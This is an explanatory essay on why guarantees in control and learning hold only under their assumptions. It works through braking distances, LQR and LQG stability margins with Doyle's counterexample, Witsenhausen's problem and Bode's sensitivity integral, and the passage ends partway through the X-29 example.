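# Why proven results in control and learning fail outside their assumptions

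## What a proven result says about a real system

Control theory is the study of how to steer a physical system towards a desired behaviour. Machine learning uses data to build predictors and decision rules. Researchers in both fields prove guarantees that a system will remain stable, reach the lowest possible cost, avoid collisions or err no more than a stated fraction of the time. Each proof is about a mathematical model, so its conclusion carries over to an actual vehicle or program only if that vehicle or program meets the proof's assumptions.

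A guarantee therefore has the form "if A holds, then C holds". Suppose an engineer proves that a footbridge will stand if no more than 200 people are on it at once. The proof applies to a crowd of 150 but not to a crowd of 230. With 230 people the bridge may fall, or it may well stand, since the engineer probably rounded the strength of the steel down. So we can't infer from the larger crowd that the bridge will fall, or from a standing bridge that the crowd was 200 or fewer. Users of guarantees can make both mistakes, by dismissing a method because its assumptions are false in the real world or by citing years of good service as evidence that the assumptions were true.

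### The basic terms of control and learning

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. In a heated house, the plant is the furnace and the rooms it warms. The controller is the device or program that decides what the plant should do next, such as the house's thermostat. Feedback means that the plant's output influences the controller while the controller influences the plant. A person in a shower who turns the tap, feels the water and turns the tap again is using feedback.

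Feedback lets engineers build precise systems out of imprecise parts, but it can also cause problems that none of the parts has alone. For example, if hot water takes ten seconds to reach the shower, an impatient bather will keep overcorrecting, and the water will swing between scalding and freezing. A system is stable when bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, as when a marble in a bowl settles after a nudge.

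A design is optimal when no other design does better on a chosen measure, within a chosen model. A satellite navigator finds the fastest route for the travel times stored in its map, but that route can be slow if a road on it has closed. An optimal design can also be sensitive to small errors in the model. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimises an average penalty for a linear plant with random noise, yet in some cases a small error in the plant's assumed gain (the strength of its response to a command) makes the loop unstable.

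A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as a commuter's habit of taking an umbrella whenever the sky is grey. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many guarantees about learning assume independent and identically distributed data, meaning that every data point comes from the same source and none affects another. Repeated rolls of one die meet this assumption, but photographs from a single car journey are not independent, because each frame closely resembles the one before it. Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a method and the data it meets in use, breaks the "identically distributed" half of the assumption.

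### From the model to the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, wrote the link between proof and machine as a formula. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. They use four ingredients: the model *m*, the design data and other offline material *x*, the real system *w* and the environment *e* in which it operates. An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property of the model and the design data, and an analyst can establish it without going near the machine. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of the real system in its environment, and observation could show it to be false. An assumption, A, is a statement about all four together, and Li and colleagues require that it be possible for A to hold and possible for it to fail. With *u* standing for the whole combination (*w*, *e*, *m*,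 *x*), the link is:

(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*u* ⊨ A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ G)

If the abstract guarantee holds for the model and the design data, and the assumption holds for the combination, then the operational guarantee holds for the real system in its environment.

A braking controller shows what goes into each slot. The US vehicle safety standard in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, describes automatic emergency braking as a system that detects an imminent collision with vehicles, objects or road users and controls the brakes automatically. Take a simple version with round numbers. In the model, a car travelling at speed *v* brakes with constant deceleration *a* after a delay *τ*, so it stops within

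*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The designers assume a top speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s². At top speed, the car travels 4 metres during the delay and 25 while braking, 29 in all. The controller applies full braking once a stationary obstacle is 35 metres away. The abstract guarantee is that the model car always stops at least 6 metres short of the obstacle.

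The design data are the brake-test logs that gave the figure of 8 m/s² and the images the designers used to train the obstacle detector. The real system is one particular car with its own tyres and camera, and the environment is the road, the weather, the light and any obstacles. The assumption has at least four parts: the car is going no faster than 20 m/s, the delay is at most 0.2 seconds, the brakes deliver at least 8 m/s², and the detector reports the obstacle by the time the car is 35 metres from it. The operational guarantee is that this car, on this road, stops before it hits anything.

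The assumptions can fail in different ways, with different results. If worn tyres reduce the deceleration to 7.5 m/s², the car needs 30.7 metres to stop. The assumption is false, but the car still stops in time, as it would at any deceleration above about 6.5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 44 metres and hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h. On a dry road with perfect brakes, the car hits the obstacle at about 29 km/h if the detector reports it at 25 metres instead of 35. The abstract guarantee remains true in all these cases because it is a claim about the model.

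Li and colleagues define an assumption as a "necessary condition" for a guarantee to hold, but in their formula the assumption implies the guarantee and not the reverse. As the example of the worn tyres shows, the property can still hold when the assumption fails, although the assumption is necessary to transfer the guarantee from the model to the road.

A problem similar to the detector case arises in robotics. Some robots run a safety filter that uses a formula, called a control barrier function, to override commands that would take the robot out of a safe region. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large learned models that run on robots, points out that the filter's guarantee is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of its own state and the model behind the formula. According to the survey, operators cope by lowering speeds, fencing off areas and keeping a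 human supervisor at hand. These measures restrict the environment or the system's use so that the assumption is more likely to hold. For the braking car, a limit of 15 m/s shortens the stopping distance on the wet road to 25.5 metres, well within the 35 available. At that speed the car can also stop in time on a dry road when the detector is late. It can't quite stop in time if the road is wet and the detector is late, because it would need 25.5 metres and have only 25.

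### Which assumptions researchers write down

Li and colleagues also examined what researchers in the field assume. They collected 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, of which 36 were on control, 43 on verification (proving that a design meets its specification) and 25 on runtime assurance (checks and interventions during operation). They looked for phrases such as "assume", "given" and "provided that", and discarded untestable statements, such as the assumption that the environment behaves reasonably, which left 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one label, so the shares below are out of 637 labels.

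| Category | What it covers | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The form of the mathematical model, its fidelity to the plant, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, other agents, human behaviour, faults, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Dynamics, actuator limits, starting state, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

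In the braking example, the constant-deceleration formula belongs to the modelling category and the detector's 35 metres to the smallest category. Li and colleagues found that perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees of feasibility or performance. One would expect the reverse, since so many unsafe actions begin with a missed obstacle. They cite a controller by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay as an example of better practice. Its safety proof explicitly assumes that no more than a fixed number of sensor measurements go missing in any window of a given length.

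Assumptions about neural networks were rare given how popular the networks are. Most papers with a network in the loop treated it as part of the general model, perhaps as a smooth function, and stated no assumptions specific to it. The few explicit assumptions mostly concerned properties fixed in training, such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. With so little stated about the network, an investigator has little basis for deciding whether it was responsible when a guarantee fails in use. Many safety and robustness guarantees also held only from specified starting states, so two methods called "robust" may cover conditions that do not overlap.

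These figures describe papers. The survey contains no measurements from deployed systems, so it cannot show how often any of the 423 assumptions is false in use. The 8.5% would be the same whether sensing and perception accounted for most failures in the field or very few. Li and colleagues also caution that their search for explicit guarantees probably favoured work on modelling and verification, that their broad "system abstraction" label may have absorbed assumptions about sensing, and that an author short of pages may leave out a condition that the engineers did check. The survey best supports the modest conclusion that readers of this literature will often have to work out the sensing and neural-network assumptions themselves.

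### When an assumption is slightly false

Few assumptions about physical quantities are exactly true, so in practice it matters how the conclusion changes when one of them is slightly wrong. The conclusion can degrade smoothly, degrade by a large factor, or fail immediately. All three can happen with a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker.

A sound enters the microphone, comes out of the loudspeaker and returns to the microphone at *k* times its original strength, then goes round again. In the simplest model, the total strength is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … times the original, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. Suppose the designer's value of *k* is always 0.01 too low.

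If the designer believes *k* is 0.50 and it is really 0.51, the total is 2.04 times the original sound instead of the expected 2. Nobody in the hall will notice this 2% error. If the designer believes *k* is 0.98 and it is really 0.99, the total is 100 instead of 50. The sound still stays bounded, as the designer concluded, but the bound is wrong by a factor of two. If the designer believes *k* is 0.995, the calculated total is 200, but if *k* is really 1.005, every pass makes the sound louder, the sum has no limit, and the loudspeaker howls until the amplifier runs out of power.

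The error is the same size in every case, but the designs differ in how close they are to the point where the conclusion stops being true. For feedback loops, control engineers measure this distance as the stability margin, which is how far the gain or the phase (the timing of the returning signal relative to the original) can change before the loop becomes unstable. The gain can double at *k* = 0.50 but can rise by only half a percent at *k* = 0.995.

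A theorem that assumes *k* equals 0.995 doesn't establish what happens at other values of *k*. That requires a separate analysis or a theorem that covers a range of values. Li and colleagues recommend publishing at least a short sensitivity analysis, showing how a result changes as an assumption about sensing, starting states or noise is tightened or relaxed. For the braking controller, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Brakes 1% weaker than assumed add about 25 centimetres to the stopping distance, which is well within the 6-metre reserve.

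### Rules that hold only over the range behind them

Engineers also use formulas that are not stated as theorems, and these have assumptions too. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(*L*/*g*), depends only on its length *L* and on gravity *g*. Its derivation replaces the sine of the swing angle with the angle itself, which is accurate for small swings. For a pendulum released at 10 degrees from the vertical, the true period is about 0.2% longer than the formula predicts. At 60 degrees it is about 7% longer, and at 90 degrees about 18%.

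A rule of this kind is derivation-limited, meaning that its derivation, or the data used to fit it, supports it only over a certain range of conditions. Outside that range the rule may still be roughly right, but it no longer has that support. The output doesn't show this, because the formula returns a number for 90 degrees just as it does for 10. The braking controller's 8 m/s² is derivation-limited in the same way if the test drivers braked only on dry asphalt below 72 km/h. A design's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers have shown that it works. The envelope belongs with the formula, though it is easy to copy the formula and leave out the envelope.

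### A learning method outside its own theorem

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) lists where its experiments depart from its theory, which papers seldom do. Its algorithm trains robots under a safety constraint by adjusting a policy in small steps. At each step it runs many simulated trials, called rollouts, to estimate which change would most improve performance and how changes to the policy would affect its safety. It then looks at the changes that satisfy a condition meant to keep the policy safe, and picks the one closest to the change that would most improve performance.

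Earlier proofs for this method required unbiased estimates, meaning estimates that are right on average. Widely used algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) do not provide them. Mestres and colleagues therefore proved a result that allows for bias. If the steps are small enough, the rollouts numerous enough and each step's condition possible to satisfy, then a policy that starts out safe will, with high probability, never exceed the safety limit during training by more than

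*c̄* = *ζ* + *ε* + (√*d* · *ζ̃* + *ε*)² / (2*α*(*β* − *Lh*))

Here *ζ* is the largest bias in the estimated safety value, and *ζ̃* is the largest bias in any component of its gradient, the direction in which safety changes fastest. *d* is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy, and *ε* is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the number of rollouts increases. *L* measures how sharply the gradient can change, *h* is the largest step, and *α* and *β* are settings of the algorithm. The bound grows smoothly with the bias but can grow steeply. For the humanoid robot in the experiments, *α* was 0.00002 and *β* was 1, so the formula multiplies the squared term by at least 25,000.

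Policies trained in simulation were run without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid had to keep its base above 0.4 metres while squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 metres while crawling. It stayed within both limits, but with a policy trained using ordinary PPO it did not. The drone flew between moving targets and avoided obstacles moving toward it.

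The experiments met only some of the theorem's conditions. Mestres and colleagues report that they used fewer rollouts than the theorem requires and that their step sizes did not satisfy the conditions of their analysis. They also lacked tight estimates of the biases. In the crawling task, they lowered the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, while the theorem covers a fixed constraint. Their policies drew actions from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, although the proof needs bounded quantities. They note that truncating the distribution would fix this mismatch without loss of performance.

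Another of their results shows how much a small departure can weaken a bound. They wanted the robot to stay safe for a whole episode with a given probability, but the constraint in that form tended to stall learning. They constrained a running total of safety costs instead and proved how the two constraints relate. The relation depends on the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later events. If the allowed chance of violation is 10% and an episode lasts 500 decisions (ten seconds at 50 per second), a discount factor of exactly 1 guarantees a 90% chance of staying safe throughout. At 0.999, the guaranteed chance is 87%. At 0.99, the value they used in training, the formula gives about minus 200%, which guarantees nothing. They also give a stricter cost limit that restores the original probability for any discount factor.

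Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and the robots behaved far better than minus 200% would suggest. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because ordinary PPO with an added penalty for unsafe states did as well on the squatting task, in both safety and performance, without a theorem to guarantee it. The new method's practical advantage was that the researchers didn't have to search for a suitable penalty weight, as they did with PPO. The evidence that these particular robots are safe comes from the trials, in simulation and on hardware, and covers only the conditions tested.

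## Optimal feedback control when the plant gain is slightly wrong

The humanoid robot stayed safe even though its experiments did not meet all the theorem's conditions. By contrast, the designer of an optimal feedback controller can satisfy every condition of an optimality theorem on paper and still get an unstable loop, because the real plant responds just over 1% more strongly than the model. Errors of that size are ordinary. The force on an aircraft's control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so speeding up from 200 to 201 metres per second raises the plant gain by about 1%.

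### The linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard optimal controller for a linear plant whose whole state the controller can measure. The state is the set of numbers, such as a cart's position and speed, that together with future commands determines what the plant does next. The dynamics are linear, meaning that the state *x* changes at the rate *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the command and *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. The controller minimizes a quadratic penalty, the integral over time of *x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*, where the matrix *Q* sets the penalty for being away from the target and the matrix *R* sets the penalty for effort. The optimal policy is *u* = −*Kx*, where *K* is a fixed matrix that a computer finds by solving one matrix equation.

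Suppose a system has a single state *x* that changes at the rate *x* + *u*, so that any disturbance grows without control, and the cost is *qx*² + *u*². The optimal gain is 1 + √(1 + *q*). For *q* = 3 the gain is 3, the rate becomes *x* − 3*x* = −2*x*, and any disturbance dies away.

Now suppose the real plant multiplies every command by *m* instead of the 1 in the model. The rate becomes (1 − 3*m*)*x*, and the loop is stable as long as *m* is above 1/3. A designer who puts little weight on deviations picks a *q* close to zero, which lowers the gain to about 2, and the loop is then stable only if *m* is above about 1/2. For every choice of *q*, the loop is stable for all *m* above 1/2, however large.

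These limits also hold for systems with more than one state. Suppose we cut a loop at the plant's input and inject a sine wave there. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and comes back with a different size and timing, which engineers record as a complex number *L* for each frequency. The controller subtracts what comes back, so if *L* = −1, the wave returns exactly as it left and sustains itself. The course notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* use an identity due to Rudolf Kalman to show that, for any LQR loop with one input, |1 + *L*| is at least 1 at every frequency, so *L* never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1.

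Both margins follow from that circle. If the true gain is *m*, the wave that returns is *mL*, and the dangerous value of *L* is −1/*m*. For every *m* above 1/2, this value lies between −2 and 0, inside the circle that *L* never enters. The gain can therefore fall to half its assumed value or rise without limit. A timing error rotates *L* around zero without changing its size, so it is dangerous only if it turns an *L* of size 1 onto −1. Such an *L* starts at least 1 away from −1. When the distance is exactly 1, *L*, zero and −1 form an equilateral triangle, so *L* must turn at least 60 degrees to reach −1, which gives the LQR its guaranteed 60 degrees of phase margin.

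Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace this robustness to Kalman's inequality. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the robustness result to plants with several inputs and to errors that are nonlinear or vary with time. Despite the "LQG" in the title, their result is for controllers that measure the full state.

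The guarantee holds only under the conditions listed in an MIT lecture, *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026): the weights in *Q* and *R* must be positive, the cost must contain no products of state and command, and every state must be measurable. A designer can introduce such products unintentionally. For example, a car's acceleration depends on both its speed (through drag) and the throttle, so penalising squared acceleration for passenger comfort puts a product of speed and throttle in the cost. Miller (1992), in a master's thesis, points out that good robustness is no longer guaranteed when the cost contains such terms.

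Optimality and robustness are also separate goals, even where the guarantee applies. In a magnetic levitation example from the MIT lecture, the designer triples the LQR gain that stabilises the plant with least effort. The resulting controller is no longer optimal for the original cost, but its phase margin is slightly over 80 degrees.

### Adding a noisy sensor

Most real controllers can't measure every state. A sensor may give a noisy reading of a motor's position but not its speed. The usual remedy is a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant using the same commands the plant receives. The filter compares its predicted measurement with the actual one and corrects its estimate of the state by a fixed multiple of the difference. That multiple depends on how much noise the designer expects in the plant and in the sensor.

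LQG control applies the LQR gain to the filter's estimate of the state as if the estimate were exact. A theorem called the separation principle shows that no controller can achieve a lower long-run average cost if the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the model is right.

By 1977, control theorists had proved that the LQR has guaranteed margins and that LQG is optimal, but they didn't know whether LQG had guaranteed margins too. In 1978, John Doyle showed by a counterexample that it has none.

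### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's plant has two states and one sensor:

*ẋ*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

*ẋ*₂ = *x*₂ + *mu* + *w*

*y* = *x*₁ + *v*

The dot means rate of change. The noise *w* pushes both states equally and has intensity *σ*, while the sensor noise *v* has intensity 1. The designer assumes that the plant's gain *m* is exactly 1 and chooses the controller that minimizes the long-run average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*².

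The equations for the regulator and the filter have tidy solutions. The regulator's command is −*f* times the estimated sum of the two states, with

*f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*)

and the filter corrects both estimates by *d* times the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, with

*d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*)

Stability depends on the closed loop's characteristic polynomial, whose roots give the rates at which disturbances grow or decay. All four roots must have negative real parts, which is possible only if every coefficient is positive. Only the last two coefficients depend on the true gain *m*:

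linear coefficient: *d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df*

constant term: 1 + (1 − *m*)*df*

Take *q* = *σ* = 60. Both square roots are then 8, so *f* = *d* = 10, and the polynomial is

*s*⁴ + 16*s*³ + 66*s*² + (16 + 200(*m* − 1))*s* + 1 + 100(1 − *m*)

The constant term is positive only if *m* is below 1.01. The linear coefficient is positive only if *m* is above 0.92, but the full Routh stability test, which adds an inequality between the coefficients, raises that lower limit to about 0.93. The loop therefore remains stable if the gain falls by less than about 7% or rises by less than 1%.

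If the designer could measure both states, the same plant with the same *f* = 10 would be stable for every *m* above 0.2, so the narrow range comes entirely from the filter. Without control, disturbances to the plant double in less than 0.7 time units, but the LQR stabilizes it easily.

The failure would also be easy to miss in a short test. At *m* = 1.02 the unstable root is about 0.044, so a disturbance takes roughly 16 time units to double, and the loop appears to work for the first few units.

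### Why such a small error matters

The filter's model receives the command *u*, but the real plant responds as if it had received *mu*. The difference, (*m* − 1)*u*, is an extra input that the filter's model omits. If this extra input persists, the filter's estimate of *x*₁ + *x*₂ ends up wrong by *d* times the extra input, and the regulator multiplies that error by *f*. The loop therefore feeds a sustained command back multiplied by *df*(*m* − 1).

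This loop behaves like the microphone and loudspeaker, with *df*(*m* − 1) in place of *k*. With *d* = *f* = 10, a gain that is 1% too high makes that product 1 and the constant term of the polynomial zero. If the gain is too low, the returning command has the opposite sign, which can cause a growing oscillation instead.

The LQG cost doesn't penalize a small gain margin, because it averages over the noises *w* and *v* while *m* stays fixed at 1. Two designs can therefore have nearly the same cost even if one fails at *m* = 1.01 and the other still works at *m* = 2. A designer who wants a margin has to make it a requirement, as robust control does by including the possible size of the model's error in the design problem.

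The upper margin, 1/(*df*), shrinks as *d* or *f* grows. Penalising errors more heavily relative to control effort raises *q* and therefore *f*, and assuming more noise in the plant raises *σ* and therefore *d*. Engineers had often used both changes as rules of thumb for making a loop less sensitive, but Doyle remarked that here they reduce the margin. With *q* and *σ* at 100 million, increasing the gain by about one part in 100 million is enough to destabilise the loop.

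The margin is small at moderate settings too. As *q* and *σ* approach zero, *f* and *d* both fall to 4, and the margin rises to its maximum of 1/16. Even the most cautious LQG controller for this cost and noise therefore becomes unstable if the true gain is 6.25% higher than the model assumes.

### Getting the margins back

A single counterexample proves that LQG has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that LQG loops are usually fragile. Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each LQG design. As a repair, he proposed designing the filter for fictitious noise, which gives up some of its optimality. Engineers developed this idea into loop transfer recovery, in which they increase the fictitious noise until the LQG loop behaves almost like the LQR loop.

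The effect of the fictitious noise depends on where it enters the plant. A gain error acts like a disturbance at the plant's input, since it adds (*m* − 1)*u* to the command. A filter designed for large disturbances there corrects for them quickly. In Doyle's example, the noise pushes both states equally, and a steady push of that kind cancels out of the measured output. Designing the filter for more of this noise makes it no better at correcting a lasting input error and makes the estimate worse.

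Sigurd Skogestad, a specialist in process control, recomputed the example in a letter to Doyle. The table gives some of his results, with *q* = 1 wherever *q* applies. The delay margin is the extra delay the loop can tolerate, in the model's time units.

| Design | Stable range of gain | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 to infinity | 61.8° | 0.270 |
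| LQG, noise on both states, *σ* = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9.0° | 0.132 |
| LQG, noise at the input, *σ* = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9.2° | 0.127 |
| LQG, noise at the input, *σ* = 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51.1° | 0.249 |
| LQG, noise at the input, *σ* = 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61.4° | 0.270 |
| PID | 0.33 to infinity | 46.1° | 0.077 |

Moving the noise to the input barely helps on its own. At *σ* = 1 the gain can rise by 8% instead of 6%, so Doyle's unusual choice of noise doesn't fully explain the poor margins. The margins recover only when the designer also assumes far more noise than there is. At *σ* = 10¹² a lasting push at the input shifts the estimated sum of the states by only about 0.0014 times the push, compared with ten times in Doyle's design with *d* = 10.

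The more robust controller also passes far more sensor noise into the commands, because its filter, designed for *σ* = 10¹², multiplies each difference between measured and predicted output by about a million when it corrects *x*₂. The controller is optimal for a noise level that nobody believes the plant has. Skogestad also recalls that LQG could have robustness problems on plants with right-half-plane zeros, which often respond to a command by first moving the wrong way. He asks how engineers handle those cases now.

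The last row of the table is perhaps the most awkward for optimal control. A PID controller computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, so it needs no filter to estimate the full state. Skogestad used his standard tuning rules and treated the plant as a pair of simple integrators, which leaves out the instability in the real equations. The resulting controller tolerates any gain above a third of the assumed value, but its delay margin is the smallest in the table, smaller even than that of Doyle's LQG design. A wide gain margin doesn't imply that a loop can tolerate delay. In Skogestad's figures for the LQR itself, raising *q* to a million lets the gain fall to 0.002 of its assumed value but cuts the tolerable delay to 0.0016 time units.

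It remains unclear whether fragile LQG loops are common in practice. Skogestad observes that engineers now use LQG almost everywhere as model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the best commands for the near future. He adds that they seldom mention poor margins, and he wonders whether sensible choices of weights have made the problem rare. Doyle had written that stable, well-behaved plants can have vanishing margins too and that examples are easy to construct, but his note didn't include one, and Skogestad asked him to share some.

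Skogestad uses Doyle's counterexample to answer reviewers of his papers who object that his control structures have no stability proof and that predictive control does. He replies that most such proofs assume perfect measurement of every state, so they are in effect proofs about the LQR. Once an engineer adds an estimator, the proof no longer covers the controller, and the margin can be as small as in Doyle's example.

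### When the second controller lacks the first one's information

Doyle's example doesn't contradict LQG's optimality, since the controller is the best one for *m* = 1. But the optimality theorem also has a condition about memory. A Kalman filter uses all the measurements and commands so far, and the theorem assumes that every controller knows everything that earlier controllers knew, which is called a classical information pattern. With this pattern, linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, the best controller is linear. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that if the information pattern isn't classical, the best controller may be nonlinear.

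In Witsenhausen's problem, two controllers act in turn on a single number. The number starts at random, with a mean of zero and, in the standard benchmark, a standard deviation of 5. The first controller observes it exactly and can change it, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the change. (The literature writes the coefficient 0.04 as *k*², with *k* = 0.2.) The second controller doesn't observe the starting value, and it measures the new number with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. It can subtract any amount without penalty, but the square of whatever remains is added to the two controllers' shared penalty.

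The two best linear rules each have a loss of 0.96. In one, the first controller multiplies the number by about 0.958, leaving it almost unchanged, and relies on the second controller to estimate it through the noise. In the other, the first controller multiplies the number by about 0.042, cancelling nearly all of it at once. The loss is high in the first case because of the noise, and in the second because large changes are heavily penalized.

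Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5. The second controller then only has to distinguish +5 from −5, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never causes an error. The cost is about 0.40423 for the first stage and about 0.00002 for the second. The total, 0.404, is less than half the best linear cost.

This works because the first controller's action carries information as well as changing the number. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Karlsson, Gattami and colleagues, 2011) calls the motive for sending information this way a "signaling-incentive" and treats the problem much like designing a code for a noisy channel. Its program alternately optimised each controller while holding the other fixed, and made no assumption about the shape of either rule. The resulting rule for the first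 controller was a staircase with four slightly sloping levels on each side of zero. Moving a number to the nearest of several levels requires a smaller change on average than moving it to one of two, though the second controller makes more errors. The first stage had a cost of 0.135 and the second 0.032, for a total of 0.16692.

Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, reached a cost of 0.166897 with a different algorithm and describes it as very close to the best known. The best linear cost is nearly six times that of the best known nonlinear rules. These numerical results show what costs controllers can achieve, but they do not prove that a lower cost is impossible.

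Rotkowitz (2006) showed, in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, that linear controllers are optimal again in this problem if one replaces the expected quadratic cost with an induced norm, which measures the worst-case ratio of the size of the output to the size of the disturbance. The two controllers and the gap in their information stay the same.

The penalty on the first controller's changes, set by *k*, also matters. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, an October preprint, Lu and Li (2026) claim to have found exactly where linear control stops being optimal under the original objective. If the starting number's standard deviation is at most half that of the noise, linear control is optimal for any penalty. With the benchmark's standard deviation of 5, their formula makes linear control optimal only if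 *k* is at least about 1.98, nearly ten times the benchmark value. They tested the boundary with direct searches at 192 combinations of penalty and starting standard deviation. The search found a nonlinear rule that beat the best linear one in 39 of them, all on the side of the boundary where their theorem rules out linear control.

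## Dynamics and actuator limits that the model leaves out

In the LQR and LQG examples, the plant carries out every command instantly, however large or sudden. Real motors lag, wings bend, computers sample sensors at intervals, and control surfaces turn at a limited speed. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell and MIT, devoted the first Hendrik W. Bode Lecture in 1989 to what such limits mean for unstable plants. In the printed version, Stein (2003) complains that his field had come to prize mathematical rigour over physical consequences, and he bases his argument on an integral named after Bode.

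### Bode's integral

Recall the test in which an engineer injects a sine wave at the plant's input and records what comes back as a complex number *L*. The sensitivity function is

*S* = 1/(1 + *L*)

and its size |*S*| compares a disturbance under feedback with the same disturbance without it. Where |*S*| is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and where |*S*| is 2, feedback doubles it. The distance from *L* to the dangerous value −1 is 1/|*S*|, so a high peak in |*S*| also means that a small error in the model can make the loop unstable.

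Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of |*S*| over all frequencies *ω*:

∫ ln|*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0, if the plant and the controller are both stable

∫ ln|*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = *π*(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …), if they have unstable poles *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on

Without control, a deviation in a plant with an unstable pole *p* grows in proportion to e^(*pt*), or at a rate set by the real part of *p* if the pole is complex. A designer who suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. The logarithm of the factor by which feedback scales disturbances, integrated over all frequencies, is the same for every controller that stabilises the plant, and unstable poles raise this total by a fixed amount. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but can't get rid of it.

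The LQR guarantee keeps |1 + *L*| at least 1 at every frequency, so |*S*| never exceeds 1 and the integral can't be positive. Bode's integral doesn't apply here because it requires a plant and a controller of finite bandwidth, and the LQR multiplies the state by a fixed gain however fast the state changes. In the earlier example, *x* changes at the rate *x* + *u* and the LQR gain is 3, so |*S*| stays below 1 and the integral is −*π*/2. If the actuator instead approaches each commanded value gradually, with a time constant *τ*, the integral becomes +*π*, however small *τ* is. With *τ* = 0.1, |*S*| peaks at about 1.26, and with *τ* = 1 or more the loop is unstable.

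### Available bandwidth

In theory, the extra area that an unstable pole adds to the integral could be harmless, because the designer can spread it over infinitely many frequencies. If the unstable pole is at 6 rad/s (radians per second, of which 6.28 make one cycle per second), the integral must equal 6*π*, or about 18.8. A designer could reach that value with |*S*| at only 1.01, but would have to hold it there up to about 1,900 rad/s, or 300 cycles per second. Over that whole range, *L* would have to trace a circle of almost exactly the right radius around −1.

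Hardware doesn't follow a model closely at high frequencies. Stein defines the available bandwidth, Ω, as the frequency up to which the designer can keep *L* close to its intended value. Above Ω, the designer can guarantee only that *L* shrinks quickly. |*S*| is then close to 1 and its logarithm close to zero, so nearly all of the integral must come from frequencies between 0 and Ω. The hardware sets Ω, so a better design method can't raise it.

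If |*S*| has the same value *M* all the way up to Ω, the integral is Ω ln *M*. Setting this equal to *πp* gives

*M* = exp(*πp*/Ω)

Any other shape has a higher peak, because the average of ln|*S*| over the range is fixed at *πp*/Ω and a peak can't be lower than the average. *M* is therefore a lower bound on the worst amplification for every controller, apart from a small error from the frequencies above Ω.

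Stein illustrates the floor by balancing a stick on his hand. With the mass at the top of a stick of length ℓ, the unstable pole is √(*g*/ℓ), which is about 3.3 rad/s for a three-foot (90 cm) stick and 5.7 rad/s for a one-foot stick. He estimates a human balancer's available bandwidth at about two cycles per second. The floor is then 2.3 for the three-foot stick, 4.1 for the one-foot stick, and 7.4 for a six-inch stick. A floor of 4.1 means that *L* comes within 0.25 of −1, so small slips of the hand are enough to drop the stick.

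### The X-29

Grumman designed the X-29, a research jet with forward-swept wings, to be slightly unstable in pitch at supersonic speeds, where this improves efficiency. An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, because raising the nose then adds lift, which raises the nose further. Below the speed of sound, lift acts further forward, so the same aircraft is much more unstable. The X-29's unstable pole reached 6 rad/s, which doubles a deviation in less than an eighth of a second. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

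He then went through the hardware in the loop to find where each part stops following its model.

| Part of the loop | Approximate limit (rad/s) |
|---|---|
| Gyroscopes and accelerometers | 120 |
| Airflow around the control surfaces | 100 |
| Hydraulic actuators | 70 |
| Fuselage, which starts to bend | 40 |
| Flight computers, at 80 samples per second | 30 to 40 |

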